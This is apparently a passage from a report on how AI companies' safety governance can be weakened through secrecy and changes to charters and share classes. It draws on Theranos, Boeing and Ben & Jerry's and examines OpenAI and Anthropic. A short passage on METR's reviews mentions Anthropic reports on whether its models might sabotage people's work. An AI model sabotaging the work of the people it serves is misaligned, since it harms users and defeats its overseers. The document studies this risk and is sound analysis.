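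The report gives outsiders an unusual chance to follow a dispute before its outcome is known. If either company releases one of these models, it could publish how many of its safety staff objected in writing and how it answered them, without naming anyone. It could do the same before using such a model widely inside the company, where objections matter just as much and are much easier to miss.

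## Secrecy: silenced staff, missing reports and unpublished agreements

Outsiders learned of most of these objections from leaks, court testimony or emails that investigators obtained after a collapse. A company that keeps its staff's warnings secret can weaken its safety governance without changing any rule, because the people who could act on a warning never hear it. But every technology company keeps secrets, and some of that secrecy improves safety. Outsiders can learn something from a company's secrecy only if they know what it is hiding and from whom.

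### Whom a company keeps in the dark

Directors can refuse a launch or dismiss the chief executive only over things they know about, so keeping information from them stops them from using those powers. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. This was a little less serious than it sounds, because in November 2022 OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a modest demonstration of technology that developers could already use, but it still meant the board had no chance to object before the release.

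Secrecy can also keep regulators and business partners from learning about problems that might lead them to withhold a licence or a contract. In a January 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need. One of them had discovered in a simulator in 2016 that MCAS could act at much lower speeds than the group believed. The group never heard about this and left MCAS out of its report on the 737 MAX. The pilots' manuals also omitted it. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged.

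Customers, investors, journalists and lawmakers can't veto a release, but they can withdraw money and trust, and they may notice when directors or regulators stop doing their jobs. Secrecy from the public is the most common kind, and it is usually the mildest if the board and a regulator can still see everything.

### Theranos

In Theranos's early years, according to Carreyrou, Elizabeth Holmes stopped the engineers building the machine from talking to the chemists whose reactions had to work inside it. Companies often divide sensitive work like this, and Apple, which Holmes admired, is well known for it. At Theranos, it meant that hardly anyone except Holmes could judge whether the whole machine worked.

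In 2010 the pharmacy chain Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, to examine Theranos before the two companies became partners. Theranos would not show him its laboratory, and Holmes rejected his proposal to compare its results with Stanford Hospital's. When Hunter told Walgreens he was suspicious, an executive replied that the company could not risk losing the deal to its rival CVS. Walgreens knew about the secrecy three years before the first patient came in, and went ahead with the partnership anyway.

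An inspector visited the Theranos laboratory in December 2013. Carreyrou writes that the company showed the inspector an upstairs room of conventional machines, while its own devices were in a room downstairs. Managers had told staff not to enter or leave the downstairs room during the visit. The inspector found only minor problems.

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, two recent graduates who worked in the laboratory, noticed that the company's devices often failed their quality checks. Tyler Shultz, the grandson of the director George Shultz, complained to Holmes by email in April 2014, received an insulting reply from Ramesh Balwani, the president, and resigned. Cheung resigned at about the same time. Both told George Shultz what they had seen, but he believed Holmes. Despite the company's secrecy towards its board, one director had therefore heard the warning from people who had run the tests.

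Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung had both signed confidentiality agreements, which Theranos used against them in 2015 after Carreyrou began asking questions for the Wall Street Journal. Two of the company's lawyers surprised Shultz at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign a statement. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Cheung received a letter threatening to sue her, sent to a temporary address she had told almost nobody about. That September she wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories anyway, and its inspectors arrived within days.

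Theranos's threats against two young employees were a much stronger warning sign than its confidentiality agreements, which are normal in Silicon Valley. The employees mainly knew that the quality checks kept failing, which was very important to patients and would not have helped a competitor.

Theranos also raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015 without giving the investors audited accounts. In its March 2018 complaint, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) compared what Holmes and Balwani had told investors with the facts:

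| What investors heard | What the SEC alleged |
|---|---|
| Theranos would earn more than $100 million in revenue in 2014 | It earned a little over $100,000 |
| The US military was using its technology in Afghanistan and on medical helicopters | The military never used it there |
| Its own machines could run a comprehensive range of tests | They ran about 12 of the more than 200 tests on its menu |

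Theranos and Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations, but the jury that convicted Holmes in 2022 heard much of the same evidence. The company's financial controller testified that it had no revenue in 2012 or 2013. Audited accounts for those years would have made a forecast of $100 million very hard to believe. Their absence was a strong early warning for investors, who could see it and could have refused to invest, but patients had no way of knowing about it.

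### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who leave a company can usually speak more freely than those who stay, so the terms of their departure matter. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many of them, that was most of what they owned.

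Daniel Kokotajlo had refused. He believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

The next day Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents containing the provision, some signed by Altman and other senior executives. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

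The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Suppose 40 people leave a safety team, ten of them with serious complaints, and only one is willing to risk a fortune by speaking. Outsiders hear one critic and may conclude that the other 39 were content. While such agreements were in force, outsiders could learn almost nothing about OpenAI's safety governance from former employees' silence. The few who did speak deserved more attention than usual, because they could lose so much money by speaking.

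In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained promises similar to those in OpenAI's. It said it had begun removing them and would not enforce the old ones. Anthropic's agreements were less serious than OpenAI's because they did not put equity that people had already earned at risk.

Withdrawing an agreement that silenced staff doesn't immediately make them feel safe to speak. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and the public. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, even though OpenAI had released its former staff from their agreements a couple of weeks earlier. Some laws now protect certain whistleblowers at AI companies, but the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 still described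 former colleagues as afraid to speak.

### Late and missing safety reports

AI companies usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Outsiders can easily measure how late a card is by comparing its date with the launch date.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card 22 days later, on 16 April. The card was six pages long and gave little detail about dangerous capabilities. Google said the first release had been experimental, but people were already using the model. Labels such as "experimental" and "preview" can let a company release a model before reporting on its safety. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Whether Google broke them is arguable,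 because they allowed companies to withhold sensitive commercial information.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without any safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly, which is rare between rivals. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. The model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. OpenAI published no system card at all for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.

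A late report can mean that the tests were late, that they went badly, or that the company finished them on time but assigned nobody to write them up. Only the last is mostly harmless. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, because few reports give the dates of the tests. The delay does show that publishing the report was not a condition of launch.

Reporting had become more prompt by the end of 2025. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model that November, and xAI did the same for Grok 4.1. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Omissions from a report are now a more useful sign than lateness, because a company whose safety governance is weakening will probably still meet a legal deadline.

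### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure openness more systematically. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes. The questions cover matters such as whether the company discloses where its training data came from, how much computing power it used, how it tested for risks and how people use its model.

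For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves and let companies contest the scores. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, which often contained new information. For the third, in December 2025, they rewrote many of the questions and gathered the information themselves when a company did not submit a report.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
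|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Part of the fall in scores between 2024 and 2025 comes from harder questions and a different group of companies, so a drop of a few points, like Google's, means very little. Meta's score almost halved, which the harder questions alone can't explain. Meta had published long technical papers on earlier Llama models but none on Llama 4, its main model in 2025.

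The index is a weak sign of hollowed-out safety governance. Many of its questions concern energy use, data workers or copyright, which have little to do with whether anyone can stop a launch. IBM scored 95 in 2025, but this doesn't show that its safety staff have more power than Anthropic's. The individual answers are more useful than the total. If a company stops disclosing its risk tests, an observer should ask why, regardless of its overall score.

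### Anthropic's trust agreement

Anthropic publicly described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 but did not publish the agreement that governs it. That year, lawyers who had been Anthropic's outside counsel explained the design in some detail in an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that without the details nobody could tell how easily.

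By October 2026 outsiders still had to infer the arrangement between Anthropic and its trust from indirect evidence. loops found a reference in Anthropic's charter to a "Voting Agreement" that the trust had apparently joined. The agreement was not public, and it might have required the trust to choose directors in certain ways. When Anthropic announced that Chris Liddell had joined its board, it did not say who had chosen him, so loops worked out by elimination that it was the trust.

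On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque and said its rules were undisclosed. Anthropic had recently met investors ahead of its stock market listing, and its executives had emphasised fast-growing revenue and technology.

Four days later Anthropic filed its listing documents. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 33 exhibits included the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders. Investors could therefore read the rules before deciding whether to buy shares. KSL reported the next day that the filing also disclosed new details, such as how shareholders would elect the board once most of the founders had gone.

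Anthropic had some excuse for the delay. Private companies rarely publish agreements with their shareholders, and the trust was an experiment that the company expected to adjust. But for three years it had also cited the trust as a reason to believe that it would put safety ahead of profit, and outsiders could not verify that claim.

The delay also makes earlier changes harder to detect. People can now compare any future amendment with the agreement of October 2026, but if Anthropic changed the agreement before then, they can't tell from the published text alone whether the trust used to be stronger.

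### The redactions in METR's assessment

METR, a research organisation, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test and control each new model. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

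METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Readers can't check most of the reasons for this estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

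This explanation is plausible, because evidence about what speeds up research could well help a competitor speed up its own, and a closer race could leave every company less time for safety. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so readers can't tell from the stated reason which motive mattered more.

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It shared its main conclusions freely, and noted that much of the withheld evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence was withheld, and that an outsider has seen it.

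A report Anthropic had published in August showed the value of that outsider. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

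The public version contained nothing false, but it left out Anthropic's doubt, which would have helped considerably in judging the risk without being much use to a rival. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

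Anthropic has let METR read unpublished material several times. It supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also shared the full text of a February 2026 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR's review (2026) covered the redactions.

Companies can also leave out information without redacting it. This looks less secretive, but it doesn't show readers where to ask questions, as a redaction would. Another Anthropic report from February 2026, on the automation of AI research, contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the company had only summarised. METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had seen some of this evidence through other work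 but had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### OpenAI's disclosure of incidents

OpenAI moved towards openness in September 2026 by introducing a process for disclosing incidents. The Hugging Face attack had given the company an obvious reason to want a better procedure.

Small incidents will be the best test of OpenAI's incident reporting. The strange messages that staff noticed in May and the server crash on 4 July harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but they would have been the most useful incidents to disclose because there was still time to act. Outsiders will gain little if OpenAI reports only incidents that another company has already noticed.

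A company that discloses more incidents will look more dangerous than a rival that discloses none, so observers should be slow to treat a rising count as bad news, at least in the first year or two. A sudden fall to zero at a company that is releasing more models would be more worrying.

### When secrecy is justified

At her trial, Holmes testified that Theranos had not told Walgreens about the conventional machines it had altered because the alterations were a trade secret. A company can always use trade secrecy as an excuse to hide problems, but it is often a legitimate reason for withholding information.

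An AI company should not publish exactly how it protects its models from theft. If its testers find that a model can help with a difficult step in making a virus more dangerous, publishing a full account of the test could help someone with that step. A newly discovered flaw in widely used software should stay secret until the software's maker has fixed it. The case for protecting trade secrets is weaker, but investors won't fund research that competitors can immediately copy. Some privacy also helps committees, because members may speak more frankly if their words won't be published.

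These arguments justify keeping particular facts from the public, but rarely from the board or from a regulator who can keep them confidential. An outsider can therefore start by asking whether anyone independent has seen the full text. METR had seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but the inspector at Theranos in 2013 never saw the room downstairs.

It also helps if the company gives a specific reason for each gap, such as "This paragraph describes an unfixed flaw in a customer's software." An independent reader can confirm that reason, and it expires when the customer fixes the flaw. A general appeal to confidentiality could justify any gap, and no one could show it to be wrong.

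Secrecy is easier to justify for facts about danger than for facts about who makes decisions. The details of a weapons test, for example, can be hazardous to publish, so a company may have no good alternative to showing them only to a trusted reader. But nobody can build a weapon or copy a model by learning who may dismiss a trustee or how many votes it takes to overrule a committee. Anthropic kept its trust agreement, which concerns decisions of this kind, secret until October 2026. OpenAI still has not published the September 2024 resolution that defines the authority of its Safety and Security Committee, though it could probably do so with few or no redactions.

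A company can pass this test too easily if it picks the independent reader, because the reader may hope to be invited back. It can also limit what the reader examines, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week of the events around the Hugging Face attack. A reader who sometimes disagrees with the company in public, as METR did over Anthropic's August report, is more credible.

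Some secrets don't fit into either group. Large parts of the commercial contracts in Anthropic's listing documents are blacked out, under an SEC rule that lets companies omit confidential terms that are not material to investors. Rijo lists chip prices among the missing terms, which is unremarkable, but also the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding. Those targets would give outsiders some idea of how much a delayed release could cost Anthropic, and so how much pressure its directors might face to let a release go ahead. They would reveal nothing about how to build a model, and they do not determine who sits on the board.

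## Changes to charters, share classes and bylaws

A company can also weaken its safety governance through properly approved changes to its legal documents. Directors, trustees and committees get their powers from these documents, so anyone who can amend them can take those powers away. Amendments leave evidence, because comparing the old and new texts shows exactly what changed, but outsiders often have neither text.

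### Who can change which rules

Companies usually divide their governance rules among four kinds of document. The table shows the usual arrangement in Delaware, where OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both incorporated.

| Document | What it typically contains | Who can amend it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Classes of shares, their votes, any public purpose | Directors propose a change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it | Anyone who orders a copy from the state |
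| Bylaws | Number of directors, committees, rules for meetings | Shareholders, and usually the directors alone | Often only insiders, but a listed company must report a change made by its directors within four business days |
| Shareholder agreement | Promises about whom each investor or founder will support as a director | The people who signed it, by whatever vote they agreed on | The signatories; a listed company must file important ones |
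| Trust agreement | How trustees choose successors, and who can end the trust | Whoever the agreement names | The trustees and the company, unless they publish it |

The charter offers the most protection. If an amendment would take away the special rights of one class of shares, the holders of that class must approve it in a separate vote. A trust with its own class of shares can therefore block an attempt to remove its right to choose directors. But Delaware's courts don't require a separate vote just because a company creates a new class with more votes, even though this reduces the voting power of existing shares. Many charters also let directors create new classes of preferred shares without a shareholder vote.

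A merger can avoid a class vote too, because shareholders receive new shares and nobody has to amend the old charter. Delaware's supreme court prevented this at Avatex in 1998, but only because the charter required a class vote on changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Readers of an AI company's charter can check for similar words.

Bylaws also matter because they often set the number of directors. Suppose a trust elects three of the five directors at Northlight, the invented company. One of the trust's appointees joins the other two directors in voting to add two seats, to be filled by ordinary shareholders. The trust still elects three directors, but they are now a minority on a board of seven. A careful charter therefore guarantees the trust a majority of the board rather than a fixed number of seats, which is how Anthropic describes its own trust's right in its listing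 document.

A Delaware company can also stop being a public benefit corporation by amending its charter. Until 2020, the amendment legally required a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority is now enough unless the charter requires more.

Even a company that keeps its public benefit status has a lot of freedom. According to *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, Delaware's courts check only whether directors considered the public benefit, not whether they weighed it correctly. The public can't sue, but shareholders can if they own 2% of the company or, once it is listed, $2 million in shares. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares. A 2% stake in a private company worth $1 trillion would cost $20 billion, so a listing lets many more people bring a case, though they would probably lose.

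### A vote count

Suppose Northlight has 100 shares with one vote each. A foundation that cares about safety holds 40 and the employees hold 15, so together they can elect directors who would delay a dangerous launch. The founders then propose to exchange their 20 shares for a new class with ten votes each.

| Holder | Shares | Votes before | Votes after | Percentage of votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
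| Foundation | 40 | 40 | 40 | 14% |
| Employees | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5% |
| Investors | 25 | 25 | 25 | 9% |
| Founders | 20 | 20 | 200 | 71% |

The proposal needs 51 votes. The founders have 20, and the investors, who want the launch to go ahead, add 25. The proposal then needs only six of the employees' 15 votes to pass despite the foundation's opposition. Afterwards, every director is still in place and the foundation still owns 40% of Northlight, but the founders can replace the whole board at the next annual meeting.

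Ten-vote shares carry a smaller fraction of the total vote as a company issues ordinary ones. If Northlight sold another 200 ordinary shares, the founders would have 200 of 480 votes, or 42%. Anthropic's founders don't face this dilution, because their special share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares the company issues.

### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had an arrangement similar to the AI companies' long before they did. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, they agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have its own board, controlled by a group of independent directors who chose their successors. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission and integrity, while Unilever controlled operations and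 finance.

Unilever and Ben & Jerry's board settled their disagreements in private for about two decades. In July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, and an activist investor intervened. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, though its failed bid for a drug company's consumer business also hurt the shares.

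In 2022, Unilever let the Israeli licensee of Ben & Jerry's keep selling the ice cream permanently, without the agreement of the Ben & Jerry's board. The directors sued, but a judge refused to block the deal. Their power came from a contract with Unilever, so when Unilever ignored them, they could do little except go to court.

Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's political activism, according to Fortune. Later in 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. In November, Magnum said that the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria to serve, after an audit of the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation. Mittal said the company had engineered the audit to discredit her. In December, Magnum introduced rules that included a nine-year limit on directors' service, which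 disqualified Mittal and two other directors, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson.

A nine-year limit is ordinary good practice. Under Britain's corporate governance code, longer service is a possible threat to a director's independence, and Enron's long-serving directors are an argument for such limits. But Magnum adopted this one in the middle of a dispute with the directors whom the limit removed. Although the limit didn't openly take away any of the board's powers, being able to decide who qualifies as a director can be as useful to a parent company as being able to dismiss one.

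The board can recover if the remaining independent directors can choose three replacements as willing to object as Mittal was. Magnum would then have changed the board's membership but not its structure. But if Magnum can keep disqualifying people it dislikes, the board's independence is mostly a formality.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter use Ben & Jerry's as a warning to AI companies. Its independent directors are an example of what they call "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who answer only to themselves. Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies Fried and Reiter know of that have had such guardians with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests.

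They leave out some well-known companies with a social purpose because the conflict between that purpose and investors' interests is milder there. Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors to override. The drug maker Novo Nordisk has outside investors, but the mission of the foundation that controls it largely agrees with their interests.

Critics usually say that guardians do too little. The company needs money from investors and work from employees who own shares, so the guardians gradually give way. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) suggests that Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce had already caused OpenAI to drift from its mission by the time Altman returned.

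Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, because neither investors nor financial incentives restrain them. In the worst outcome, which they call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and also set back their own mission. They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where a board that wanted to stop certain sales ended up making them permanent. They think the same happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the attempt to dismiss Altman endangered the company and many of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left.

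These are only two cases, and neither is clear. OpenAI's may be weak evidence about guardians who defend a mission, since the independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust. At Ben & Jerry's, the guardians lost because Unilever could act without them. That also supports the usual criticism, since a board with more power to enforce its decisions might have succeeded. The paper discloses that Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

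Their warning to regulators is more persuasive. If only one or two AI companies have guardians, rivals without them can take whatever business the guardians turn down. A guardian could still prevent harm by delaying a model that nobody else can build yet, but only until a competitor caught up.

Fried and Reiter call Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's guardians "fully insulated" because investors could not remove them. Anthropic's were only partly insulated when their paper was published in May 2026, since a large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust. In their summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they add that the same majority could remove the directors the trust had appointed. They expect this "kill switch" to discourage Anthropic's guardians from doing too much, though it also makes them more likely to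 do too little.

### What OpenAI's restructuring kept and lost

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the restructuring in October.

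| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares, and a right to more if their value rises enough |
| Duty of those running the business | The mission came before profit | They balance the mission with shareholders' interests, but consider only the mission on safety and security |
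| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the directors |

The Foundation therefore kept its most important power, but the business's directors gained more freedom to consider profit outside safety and security. How much more depends on which decisions count as safety decisions, which OpenAI has not said publicly. For example, launching a weaker model early to win customers might seem a purely commercial decision, even if it pushed competitors to hurry.

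Whether the Foundation lost money by giving up the caps depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion, an invented figure. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the Foundation would have received $200 billion under the old terms and would receive $312 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the Foundation would have received $2 trillion under the old terms and would receive $780 billion with the stake. The two arrangements pay the same at about $1.35 trillion. This leaves out the Foundation's right to extra shares, which would narrow the gap at high payouts.

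The caps also affected safety, because an investor who has already reached the cap gains nothing from further profit and so has less reason to support a dangerous gamble that might make the company several times more valuable. Without the caps, investors share in the largest possible gains, which are also the ones most likely to come from very powerful AI. This change in incentives may matter more for safety than how much the Foundation receives.

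### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI also changed how it describes its mission. On its tax return for 2023, the nonprofit said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On its return for 2024, filed in November 2025, it said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In February 2026, Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, pointed out in The Conversation that the word "safely" was gone.

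The change to the summary on OpenAI's tax return is less serious than it sounds. OpenAI used nearly the same short version in its 2018 charter of principles, when few people doubted that it cared about safety. The restructuring agreements, which mention safety many times, give someone the power to stop a model, while the summary does not. A company with sound governance could easily have made the same edit to match its other documents.

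The fact that OpenAI dropped the words about financial return received less attention but is more informative. It dropped them just as it removed the caps on investors' profits, so the new wording reflected a real change in the company's legal structure.

### What a stock market listing could change at OpenAI

If OpenAI sells shares to the public, it will probably need a new charter. That would be a convenient time to change other terms, because most readers would focus on the price. OpenAI would also have to publish its charter, bylaws and important agreements, so outsiders could see some of the rules they have been asking about.

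A listing would reduce the Foundation's share of the profits without necessarily reducing its control. If the new shares made up 10% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's 26% would become 23.4%. Its right to appoint directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake, so the right should survive unless someone amends it. This right is the first thing to check in a new charter, along with the rule that directors ignore shareholders' interests on safety and security.

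The two attorneys general can slow a harmful change, but they can also agree to one, so their involvement doesn't guarantee that the terms will last. If OpenAI asks for changes, much will depend on whether the public sees the request before the attorneys general respond.

### Anthropic's trust before the offering

Anthropic explained in 2023 that it had created the trust's special shares, Class T, when it closed a funding round that year. The trust would gain its board seats in stages. In *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, outsiders who later obtained the company's charter tried to work out the timetable. The final stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the directors determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

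Even outsiders who had the charter couldn't be sure how much power the trust had. The eight-month period began with a decision by the directors, not when the money arrived, and outsiders couldn't see when the directors made that decision. One reader concluded that the trust probably already had the right to three of the five board seats, because Anthropic had reportedly raised $13.7 billion by November 2024.

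Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow as the trust gained seats. It is reasonable for an untested design to include a way to correct mistakes, but this one also allowed investors to help abolish a trust that might have to resist their wishes.

loops read the charter in force in early October 2026 and found nothing that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary ones required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. Someone who read only the charter would have thought the trust much safer than it was.

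The charter also protected the trust by requiring Anthropic to notify it before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then try to stop the step through the directors it had chosen.

### Five classes of shares

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders. The new structure took effect when the company listed on the stock market in November.

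| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
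| T | The trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |

The founders' control no longer depends on how much of the company they own. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. According to Lichtenberg, each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and their combined holdings make up roughly a tenth of the company. Even if the founders gave away 98% of those shares, they could keep their say over the special share.

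If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the special share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, they contribute about 29.9 percentage points of the total and the special share adds about 30.1, so the proposal gets 60%. Class A shareholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are divided, but they can't outvote the founders when a majority of them agree.

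Special shares for founders are too common to be much of a warning sign. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's combination of a founders' share, an employees' class and an independent trust is far more unusual, so the relationship between the three deserves more attention than the founders' share itself.

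### Who can now overrule the trust

Outside investors have lost most of their influence. Class A shares together carry less than half of the general vote, so their holders can't pass anything the founders oppose. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but their shares carry no general vote.

The founders can't remove the trust's directors with the general vote, because it elects only the other three. But if Mowshowitz is right about the October filing, the founders can still overrule the trust with the employees' support. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' class as a source of tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

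The strength of this check depends on how many employees have to agree. If 5,000 employees (an invented number) had one vote each, a simple majority would take 2,501 votes and a three-quarters majority 3,750. Management could win 2,501 votes during a popular product launch, but winning 3,750 would probably require a real loss of confidence in the trust. The terms belong in the prospectus section titled "Description of Capital Stock", and any later change to them would be one of the clearest signs that the trust was becoming weaker or stronger.

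The trust can also fill only three of the seven board seats entirely by itself because, as Zinner notes, one of its four seats requires an additional approval. It must give advance notice of new trustees to the board's nominating committee, whose members include the company's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. This gives management time to argue against someone it expects to be difficult, though notice alone does not let management veto the choice.

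The trust's influence is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous can advise the company or help replace directors, but can't order the company to stop the release.

### Protection from investors or power for the founders

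According to Popular AI, the new structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, or it could concentrate authority over Claude in a small group.

Much of the structure supports the view that it protects the trust. Before the offering, a large enough majority of shareholders could have ended a trust that cost them too much money. Now investors can't do that without the founders' agreement. If the trust's directors delay a profitable model for six months, shareholders can complain or sell, but they can't elect a new board majority to release the model. Suppliers still have some leverage because Anthropic depends on them for chips and financing, though Zinner points out that we can't infer from these contracts alone that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

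The other reading is also right, because the trust has to supervise the founders as well as resist investors. The founders run the company, control the election of three directors and need only the employees' support to overrule the trust. Rijo adds that Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities. At the offer price, each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which reduces the personal gain from a risky launch but leaves each with about $4 billion.

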